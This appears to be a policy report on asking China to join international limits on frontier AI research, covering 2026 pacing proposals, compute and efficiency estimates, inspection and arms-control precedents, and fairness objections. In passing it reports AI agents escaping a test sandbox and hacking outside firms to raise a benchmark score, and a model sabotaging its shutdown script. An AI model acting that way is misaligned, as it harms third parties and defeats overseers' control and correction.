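# Asking Authoritarian States to Restrain AI Research: Arguments, Verification and Arms-Control Precedents

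## What is being asked, of whom, and why research is included

International restraint on AI research is the proposal that states should jointly limit work that makes AI systems more capable. Restraint means any deliberate limit a state puts on AI work under its control, from a slower pace to a ban. The idea is several years old, but it entered ordinary politics in 2026, when the heads of several American companies called for "pacing", or slowing the advance of frontier AI without stopping it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If only American companies slowed down, less cautious developers might overtake them. Much of the debate was therefore about whether it was useful to ask China and other authoritarian states to take part, and whether to believe them if they agreed.

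### The calls of 2026

The sequence began on 4 June with *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. They argued that the trend pointed towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, and that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", but it did not offer to stop alone. Favaro and Clark wrote that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to check the others, and that somebody would have to settle what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who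 adjudicates.

On 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-hosting firm Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported more than 1,100 initial signatories, and by mid-September there were nearly 1,400.

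The signatories asked for less than their title suggests. They wanted the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing. They did not call on any company to slow down at that moment, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their reason for seeking government support, given in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, was that each company "and country" faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

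Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable version of the agent swarm in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. In the first step of his plan, frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments, including the United States, "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments" as far as they can, while acknowledging how hard it is to verify compliance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted favourable responses from Sam Altman of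 OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Beijing rejected Amodei's essay within two days.

In November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the American rules that keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Since September, his wording had changed from "authoritarian governments" to China, and the subject of coordination had become safety, which may or may not include the pace of development.

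### Three meanings of "asking"

A public call is the weakest kind of request. Everything in the sequence above is a public call, and their authors mostly addressed Washington. Such calls are easy to make and bind nobody. Beijing does not have to answer them, although Chinese ministries chose to reply.

In a diplomatic request for a pledge, one government asks another for a promise without inspectors. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a similar recommendation, that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth. The recommendation includes preparing verification measures, so IFP evidently sees the guidelines as a step towards something firmer. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline would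 let the two governments talk after an accident but would not limit the pace of research.

Proposing a binding, verified agreement means asking for the most and offering the most in return. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one that would halt dangerous advances in capability and leave present-day AI in use. Such an offer usually comes with inducements or threats. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that fixes it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The terms Favaro and Clark set in June also describe a binding, verified agreement.

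If a government has often broken promises that nobody could check, that is a good reason to distrust its pledge. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an agreement under which inspectors would probably catch a breach, since inspection is meant to make trust less necessary. Amodei's phrase "attempt to coordinate" could mean either a pledge or an inspected agreement, though his remark about verifying compliance suggests the latter.

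### Which governments matter

An authoritarian state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers in free elections and whose courts and press do not constrain those rulers. Political scientists score countries on these features, and this report uses the term descriptively, as they do. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the Gulf monarchies all qualify, as do dozens of states that do no advanced AI work.

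Very few authoritarian states have both the people and the compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for building and running AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that companies in the United States and China are far ahead in frontier models, which leaves China as the only authoritarian state near the frontier. China has skilled researchers and several strong laboratories, but its weakness is chips. Anthropic, in an essay on two scenarios for 2028, puts democracies substantially ahead in compute and credits American and allied innovation together with export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic knows the subject, but it also has an interest in this account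 because it competes with Chinese developers and has lobbied for those controls.

Russia has no laboratory close to the frontier, and its consent matters mainly if an agreement is to become general. States with large data centres matter because a developer in another country can rent their chips and train a model remotely. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both monarchies with ambitious data-centre programmes, could therefore host work that their own researchers have no part in. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, wanted Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

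### Limits on training runs, on deployment and on research

A limit on training runs caps the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a single model. A typical proposal sets the cap at a power of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP. An inspector would need to know which chips ran together and for how long.

A limit on deployment governs who may use a finished model, for what, and after which tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) lists "release gate regulation" among the possible next steps for domestic rules, along with pre-approvals and usage reports from data centres. The United States imposed such limits in the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers.

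A limit on research covers work done before and between large training runs, including small experiments, new training methods and tests of new model designs. Restricted research is the part of this work that an agreement would forbid, mainly work that makes frontier models more capable. The line is hard to draw because safety research and product development use the same people and chips. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work to escape it. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. They observe that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does.

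*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check. In the paper's illustrative example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. A government could therefore accept a limit on research and still sell AI services to anyone it likes. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress in which AI improves AI, by one year.

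### Why a cap on training runs is not enough

Research limits are the most intrusive of these options and the hardest to define. The main argument for including them is that a cap on training runs limits how much computation is used, but not how capable the resulting model is. Research raises algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. OpenAI researchers observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that gains from hardware and gains from algorithms multiply together, and that neither is negligible over the long run.

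Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the size of the effect. They took 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks and fitted a statistical model that gives each AI model a single capability number, C. They then related C to training compute, F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the amount by which capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To isolate k, they compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA series. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so differences in their capability come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

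Suppose an agreement caps every training run at 10^26 FLOP while research continues freely. After two years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 6 × 6 × 10^26, or 3.6 × 10^27, FLOP at the start, and a result that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start needs only 2.8 × 10^24. At a realistic working rate, about 30,000 H100-equivalents (each the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip) perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. Two years later, about 830 could produce the same result in that time.

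Ho and colleagues also estimate that, with training compute held constant, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year on their capability scale, while the frontier as a whole was rising by 0.55. On these figures, a freeze on compute would leave more than half the annual progress in place, and two years of the remaining progress would slightly exceed the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

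The factor of six is uncertain, mostly because k is estimated from only three model families. The table applies other values from Ho and colleagues to the same two-year cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | What a 10^26 FLOP run is worth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | Bottom of the full range | 10^26 |
| 4× | LLaMA 2 family | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 6× | Central estimate | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 9× | Central estimate for the models with the best algorithms | 8.1 × 10^27 |
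| 20× | LLaMA 3.1 family, which Ho and colleagues themselves distrust | 4 × 10^28 |
| 50× | Top of the full range | 2.5 × 10^29 |

Many efficiency improvements help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which one technique improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and four times at 10^25. Ho and colleagues assumed that the rate of improvement is the same at every scale, and their data come from years in which training runs kept growing. Under a fixed cap, some of those gains might never appear, and the estimate of six would then be too high. Developments in 2026 suggest it could instead be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who attributes a very large part of the recent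 acceleration in AI research to compute efficiency rather than more compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A 10^26 cap in force throughout that year would not have affected most of them. Public estimates of the models' compute have typically been too high. Kaplan adds that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Experiments also use compute, so Larsen and Dean propose limiting research by counting the chips it uses.

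One alternative to a FLOP cap is to limit the result of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Better algorithms lower the loss, so a loss limit covers gains that a FLOP cap misses. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A state could therefore make its models much more capable while staying within a loss limit.

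Two other arguments for including research do not depend on the size of training runs. The first is that some dangers arise before a developer releases anything. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that, by OpenAI's account, it never intended to release, so a rule about public release would not have covered it. The second concerns AI systems that do the research themselves. Anthropic regularly has its models speed up code that trains a small AI model. Its best result averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world gain, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but the task is small-scale efficiency research. If each generation of models finds the methods for training the next, a limit that exempts research would leave out the process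 that most worried the people who called for pacing.

### The vocabulary of arms control

Proposals for a binding agreement borrow their terms from nuclear and chemical arms control. Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. Favaro and Clark distinguish it from detectability, which is a lower standard. They think even detection is much harder for AI than for earlier weapons, because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and the inputs are general-purpose. Their example of a successful regime is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and let inspectors observe. They note that such regimes took decades to build.

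National technical means are the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence a state uses to check another state without its help. They can reveal a large building with a heavy power supply, but they are much less likely to reveal what the chips inside are computing, so an agreement needs on-site access to check that. A declared site is a laboratory or data centre that a state has reported to inspectors and opened to monitoring. Belfield's proposed international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor domestic rules, which could include usage reports from data centres. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do a similar job inside companies. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes them as independent outsiders with access to internal models, logs and communications, and calls the science of verification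 "nascent".

Monitoring declared sites gives no direct information about undeclared ones. The traditional remedy for covert restricted research is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place where a party suspects a breach. A party must already suspect a breach to request one, so challenge inspections depend on intelligence, defectors or some visible trace.

Breakout is a move from compliance to a decisive forbidden capability before others can respond. Its danger depends on how far a state can advance while still complying. If an agreement capped training runs but left research free, a state could keep every run below 10^26 FLOP for two years while improving its algorithms. At the sixfold annual rate used earlier, a single forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP would then achieve what would have taken 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP on the day the agreement began.

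## The case for and against asking

American officials have mostly responded to the idea of joint restraint by predicting that China would not take part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads Washington's AI talks with Beijing, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, quoted him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) but still wanted him to raise pacing with Beijing.

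### "The Chinese won't pause"

Bessent argues from two premises, that China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does and that a Chinese victory in the race would be ruinous. In *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, Gonzalez (2026) reports Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won. These premises imply that the United States should not stop alone. For the argument to count against asking China to stop, it must also be true that China would continue even if the United States offered to stop too.

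Hardly anyone proposes a unilateral pause on AI research. In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one speaker proposes a mutual and enforceable pause, and the other keeps replying that a unilateral one would be madness. Alexander quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China also signs. He also quotes the researcher David Krueger, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then everyone else.

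There is little evidence for the further premise. Chinese ministries did reject Amodei's September essay, but the essay also urged Washington to stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence of how they would answer an offer that bound both sides. The Trump administration was in no position to make such an offer. It had "flatly rejected" the industry's calls to slow down, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*.

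Beijing has agreed to quite a lot on narrower matters. Eight days after ruling out a pause, Bessent told Curi and Caputo that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that by 26 September the two governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that month on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Lawder and Freifeld (2026) say in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* that Trump was the one who held back on limits, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

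### Only one side would obey

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, make the fullest case against an agreement. The central argument of Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The United States and its allies enforce treaties through domestic law, so their companies would more or less obey a limit.
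2. The Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers did not.
3. A limit that only one competitor obeys gives the other an advantage.

They conclude that AI arms control would harm the United States, and that Beijing favours it partly for this reason. They accuse China of exploiting trade agreements in the same way, by using its access to foreign markets while blocking enforcement at home. They compare China to Germany, which broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and to the Soviet Union, whose record of compliance they call "extremely poor". They write that Washington often had to rely on deceptive opponents while its own institutions prevented it from cheating.

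The third premise holds only if nobody detects the breach or nobody responds to it. Versailles is an awkward precedent here because Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other powers knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to act. By their account, the failure was in enforcement rather than inspection. A government that had reorganised its industry around a slower AI schedule might likewise prefer to overlook an ambiguous inspection report, so an agreement would need to settle in advance what a breach allows the other side to do.

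The second premise is about what the Party wants, since it clearly has the power to order laboratories either to keep a treaty or to ignore it. Whether it would order them to keep it depends on what it expected to gain from cheating and how likely it thought it was to get caught. Dodge and Hochberg more or less accept this when they write that China will take part only as far as its leaders see a comparative advantage in it. Their claim that authoritarian governments are generally worse at keeping agreements can be tested statistically, and two cases are not enough to establish it.

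They argue from history that a country that honours a ban stops learning about the banned technology, while a cheat goes on learning. This matters more for research than for missiles. If American scientists gave up work on new training methods, they might not know what a covert Chinese project could achieve or what traces it would leave. An agreement could let each side do a small amount of restricted research at declared sites to maintain that knowledge, but this would permit some of the dangerous work to continue.

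### Nothing to count

Arms control traditionally works by counting things and capping the number. Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI gives inspectors nothing suitable to count. Within one day the same model might do legal drafting, compose phishing emails and help with protein design, and an inspector would find no change in any inventory. What the two countries compete over is chip time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity, and none of these, in their view, is open to inspections or ceilings. (By their own note, Claude largely wrote this part of the essay, from a conversation with one of them.)

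Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, is more sympathetic to the nuclear comparison but reaches a similar conclusion in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Amir thinks nuclear arms control, with its red lines, thresholds and crisis channels, is a good model for AI rules. But Amir thinks it fails as a means of enforcement, because inspectors cannot examine a model the way they can examine a centrifuge cascade.

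Both essays are right about limits on use. An inspector who looks at a data centre cannot easily tell a legal brief from a phishing email. But a limit on training or research can apply to chips, which are physical objects that somebody made and sold. Dodge and Hochberg themselves call hardware the most visible of the chokepoints and want Washington to control where it goes, including "the chips already in the wild". If American officials can track chips well enough to deny them to China, inspectors with legal access to Chinese data centres should be able to count many of them.

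That reply applies to large clusters, but much less to small experiments and still less to a new idea a researcher works out on a whiteboard. Alexander's pro-pause speaker says that the mathematics of monitoring "mostly works out" and that the monitoring would be less intrusive than past nuclear monitoring, but *Every Debate On Pausing AI* contains no calculation.

### Standing, and time to catch up

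In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and Xi has since spoken at its launch. Dodge and Hochberg see the organisation as a way for Beijing to pose as the architect of AI governance while writing rules that spread technology to China and delay the United States. They cite as a precedent Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. They infer that a request for restraint would give a rival standing and time.

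The loss of standing is probably small. Washington already holds trade summits with Beijing, and a meeting about AI adds little to the recognition China already has. Atoms for Peace is also an odd comparison for a limit on research, because its purpose was to share technology, which a joint slowdown need not do.

The worry about time is more serious, but how serious depends on the kind of limit. If an agreement caps capability at the level American companies have already reached, they stop, Chinese laboratories catch up, and the lead disappears without anyone cheating. Suppose instead that both sides agree to halve their rate of progress when China is six months behind. The gap in capability stays the same, but Chinese developers now need a year to cover it, so the American lead doubles in calendar time.

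Americans therefore have reason to object to a ceiling, and the Chinese have reason to object to a limit on pace. Negotiators could combine the two, for instance with a slower pace now and a shared ceiling later, but any limit would affect who is ahead.

### Denying chips instead

Some opponents of asking would instead withhold AI technology from China. The United States and its allies control most of the advanced chips, chipmaking tools and specialised expertise that frontier AI requires, and they can restrict access to them without anybody's consent. These opponents believe that China's intentions are hostile and unlikely to change, but that outsiders can limit its capabilities. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that Washington should deny AI technology to China as broadly as possible and should itself go "as quickly as possible". Anthropic shares part of this position. Its *Two scenarios for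 the US and China in 2028* states that democracies must lead and that the main task is to avoid squandering an advantage they already have.

Advocates of denying China advanced chips concede that the controls have gaps. Dodge and Hochberg list a Singapore fraud case over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services. They also cite independent estimates that give the chokepoints a half-life of five to ten years, and think the longer end can be reached only with proper policies and controls. Amir adds in the Australian Institute of International Affairs article that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei. Bessent noticed in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that Washington allows them to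 buy, because China was trying to build its own. He thought it was probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A bigger difficulty is that denial slows Chinese developers but does nothing to keep American models under control, and the July break-ins came from an American company. Dodge and Hochberg take the control problem seriously. They cite a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model, when not explicitly told to allow its own shutdown, sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. It is hard to see how developing AI as quickly as possible would make models easier to control.

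The Cairo Review objects instead that American pressure risks a conflict with China and undermines progress towards a global safety framework. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI powerful enough to provide one.

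The United States has pursued chip controls and agreements with China at the same time. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Later that week Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported. So chip controls do not rule out every agreement. They may well rule out some, since a slowdown would require a great deal of Chinese laboratories, while a promise about military decisions requires nothing of them. Beijing might want the controls lifted in return for a slowdown, and bargaining models give some idea of when that trade would make sense.

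### A regime's interest in control

The main positive argument for asking appeals to the Chinese leadership's self-interest. The Party's core interest is to stay in power, and an AI system that escaped human control and caused nationwide chaos would threaten that. The Center for American Progress therefore reasons that Beijing has purely selfish grounds to discuss limits, as "a cold-blooded calculation in the service of regime preservation". Its report cites Xi's speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, in which he called on governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

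The same report also supports an objection. It suggests that the Party trusts its own laboratories and worries mainly that an American company will rush out a dangerous model. If so, Beijing would most like the United States to accept limits while China accepts none, which is what Dodge and Hochberg suspect it wants. The argument shows that Chinese leaders could want a limit, but more evidence is needed to show that they would accept one on their own laboratories, and a speech is weak evidence of that. Chinese writers also use the phrase "loss of control" in several senses, as Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted, so it is unreliable common ground.

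Evidence might persuade Chinese leaders more than argument would. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and let the Chinese side ask questions. It quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, who similarly recommends showing honestly what American developers are observing and what they are doing about it. If Chinese leaders came to think that their own models could behave this way, they would have a reason to restrain their laboratories.

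### Agreement without trust or shared values

A related argument is that governments sign agreements because they expect to benefit, so they don't need to trust each other or share values. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) described both countries as pursuing logical economic and geopolitical aims. They warned that unchecked escalation by either could undermine global security, and urged Trump to strike an "AI deal".

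Shared danger gives each side a reason to want the other to stop, but that danger alone doesn't give either a reason to stop, because each might do best if the other stopped alone. In an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir distinguishes a pause from restraints that benefit a government whatever its rival does. A pause requires each government to give up an advantage today on the assumption that its rival is doing the same, so it collapses at the first suspicion of cheating. Amir's two examples of the other kind of restraint are a rule that humans must authorise lethal force, since an army that lets its own systems escalate endangers itself first, and a crisis line between the major powers.

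Those are very close to what Washington and Beijing agreed to between September and November 2026. That fits Amir's account, and also means the agreements so far are poor evidence that China would accept a slowdown.

### Finding out by asking

Supporters also argue, more modestly, that nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what it would accept, that little would be lost by asking, and that either answer would be useful. The supporter in Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* concedes that China might refuse, but wants to make the offer and have a preliminary framework ready in case an alarming event changes minds in both capitals. This speaker also thinks China has the stronger incentive to stop, because it is losing the race. The Center for American Progress calls it "far more foolish" not to test the opening than to try and fail.

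Public statements are a poor guide to a government's position. Anyone who judged American policy by what Bessent said on 8 September would have been surprised by his statement on 16 September. Beijing's public statements are no more reliable as a guide to what it would accept in private.

Beijing's refusal of a detailed private offer would be stronger evidence that it is unwilling to accept a slowdown than its rejection of an essay like Amodei's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would accept a balanced, inspected slowdown. A willing government might still reject the essay 80 per cent of the time, because of its author and its passage on chips, while an unwilling one would reject it 95 per cent of the time. A rejection should then lower the observer's estimate to about 27 per cent. If a willing government would refuse the private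 offer only 20 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one would still refuse 95 per cent of the time, a refusal should lower the estimate from 30 per cent to about 8.

Acceptance is harder to interpret than refusal, because a government that planned to cheat would also accept. It would be less willing to accept inspections, so a government's answer to an offer that includes them is better evidence of its intentions than its answer to an offer of mutual promises.

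Asking also carries some risk. *MAD problem* reports that some people in China suspect American laboratories of using safety concerns to control AI development, and see requests to share safety data as a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets. A clumsy request could confirm that suspicion. Asking might also lead American companies to hold back, expecting a deal that never comes, although there was little sign of this in 2026.

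### What democracies cannot do alone

If AI is dangerous because of what it can do, it is dangerous whoever builds it. A slowdown among democracies leaves developers elsewhere free to build the same systems. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* concludes that governance "cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition". It proposes a United Nations process on verification, and a body with wider legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

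This argument shows that an agreement with China would be worth having, but not that one is available. It also understates what a coalition can do. Most frontier models are American, so a slowdown in the United States alone would delay the most dangerous systems by up to the length of the American lead. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment, the work of making models do what their developers intend. If the Chinese laboratories are less than a year behind, the coalition cannot gain that much time by itself and needs either their agreement or a longer lead.

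Some useful measures do not require reciprocity. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their research on alignment and control. It argues that the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could use the findings to make their own models safer.

### Fairness and complicity

Chinese critics have concentrated on whether such a request is decent, which is a separate question from whether it would work. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". In a Global Times report described by Stan, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that the essay accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while advocating restrictions meant to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic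 competes with Chinese open-source models.

When the leader in a race asks the follower to stop, its self-interest damages its credibility and its standing to complain if the follower refuses. The warning can still be true, and if the danger is real, China has a reason to act on it whoever gives it. The leader can repair some of that damage by accepting the rule first. China Central Television, the state broadcaster, made this a condition in late August, saying that if Washington wants to talk about rules, it must first prove that they bind its own companies, starting with investigations and outside audits.

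The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has already done most of this. Washington held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, unrestricted in the American market. An Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier developers from January 2028. But the federal framework is secret, so Beijing can hardly treat it as proof. Congress and several organisations have demanded its release.

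A request that preserves the asker's lead is harder to defend. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Tong Zhao, a specialist in nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in *MAD problem* why such promises are poorly received in China. Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country, and the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century have left officials wary of deals that might lock China into second place.

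One way to test whether the terms are fair is to reverse them. Suppose China were ahead and proposed a joint slowdown that kept it ahead, while denying American companies the chips they needed to catch up. Washington seems very unlikely to accept that offer. *MAD problem* reports that Bessent said in April that if the United States doesn't win in AI, "then it's game over". An American offer on the same terms therefore has a weak claim to be fair.

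The defence of unequal terms is that the two cases differ. If an authoritarian government would use AI to entrench itself and dominate others, then it matters who leads, and unequal terms might be justified to the people that government would harm. This argument has some force, particularly for people who live under such a government, but it gives the Party no reason to sign. To get a signature, the asker has to offer something the Party values, such as chips, a share of the benefits or an end date for the unequal terms.

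Complicity in repression has received much less attention. A democracy that asks China to limit research is asking the Communist Party to police Chinese scientists. In practice that could mean reading their messages, restricting their travel and imprisoning those who continue the research, with no independent court to hear an appeal. The Center for American Progress notes that Xi has cracked down on Tibetans, Uyghurs and rights activists and that China is the leading exporter of surveillance equipment and other tools of repression. It still recommends talks but does not discuss how Beijing would enforce an agreement.

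The usual tests of complicity are whether the asker could foresee the wrong, whether its request contributed to it, and whether it could have achieved the same end with less harm. Repressive enforcement would be easy to foresee. It is less clear that the request would contribute to it, since the Party already watches its scientists and needs no foreign encouragement. However, an international agreement could make the policing look more respectable.

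Whether a request passes the third test depends on its terms. A limit on how many chips may serve restricted research requires inspectors to watch buildings and machines, while a ban on particular ideas requires somebody to watch people. An asker who cares about complicity should therefore prefer the chip limit, and could also insist on protection for scientists who report breaches. Refusing to ask also raises a moral problem, because Chinese scientists and everyone else would then live with whatever risks an unrestrained race creates.

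### Public calls and verified agreements

These arguments bear very differently on a public call, an unverified pledge and an agreement with inspectors.

| Objection | Public call | Unverified pledge | Verified agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will refuse | Little force: a refusal costs almost nothing | Little force | Little force: it predicts a failed negotiation, not a harmful treaty |
| Only one side would obey | No force: a call binds nobody | Full force | Depends on the chance of detection and the will to respond |
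| There is nothing to count | No force | Adds to the danger of cheating | Strong for small experiments, weaker for large data centres |
| The rival gains standing and time | Slight | Some standing, and time if only one side slows | Depends on whether the limit is a ceiling or a pace |
| Denial works better | No force | No force while the controls stay | Strong if Beijing's price is an end to the controls |
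| The terms are unfair | Strong when a competitor makes the call | Strong | Better terms can meet it, at some cost to the American lead |
| The asker becomes complicit | Slight | Strong: outsiders cannot see the policing | Weaker if inspectors watch machines |

Chinese complaints about Amodei's motives are mainly an argument against public calls by companies. A government, unlike a chief executive, can offer to open American data centres to Chinese inspectors or to change export controls. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute gave Stan's Global Times source another reason to distrust such calls. Once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security, Liu argued, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", so Beijing has reason to suspect that a government is behind a company's essay.

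The strength of the rule-of-law argument against a verified agreement depends on whether inspectors would find serious breaches early, and the objection about counting matters most to that question.

### The facts in dispute

People could settle their moral differences and still disagree about whether to ask, because they believe different things about the world. The dispute depends mainly on these claims:

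- Chinese leaders would refuse a slowdown even if it bound American companies equally and left China a way to catch up.
- They regard loss of control as a danger from Chinese models as well as American ones, and fear it enough to accept limits at home.
- Authoritarian governments break agreements more often than democracies do, including agreements with intrusive inspections.
- Inspectors can measure how much compute a declared site spends on restricted research, and can tell that work from ordinary business.
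- A covert project small enough to escape detection could still make important advances.
- Other governments would learn of a serious breach, and act on it, before the cheat had gained a decisive capability.
- The American lead is long enough for democracies to slow down alone, and chip controls can preserve it for years.
- Washington would hold its own companies to an agreement, and could prove to Beijing that it was doing so.

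## Formal models of restraint between rivals

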